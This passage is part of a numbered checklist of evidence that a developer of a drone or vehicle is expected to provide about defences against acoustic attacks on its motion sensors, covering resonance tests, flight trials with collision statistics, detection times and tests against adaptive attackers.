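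4. A list of every sensor that affects position or balance, and simultaneous recordings from all of them while the attack sound plays. Without these recordings, a claim that the backup is independent is only an assumption.
5. Resonance tests of the motion sensors in the finished vehicle, with the range, spacing and loudness of the test tones. The manufacturer should repeat them if it changes the chip, casing or mount.
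6. Flights or drives in which the vehicle responds to the false readings and outside equipment measures its path. The report should include every attempt. Ten flights without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 26%, and it takes roughly 300 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.
7. The time the vehicle takes to detect an attack, its false-alarm rate and its stopping distance at full speed. The developer should also show how the vehicle holds its position or lands without the localiser.
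8. Tests of each defence against an attacker who knows how it works, including one who varies the sound or causes a slow drift.
9. A statement of which laws apply to the vehicle and from what date, with a plan for testing and delivering a fix if someone finds a weakness after sale.
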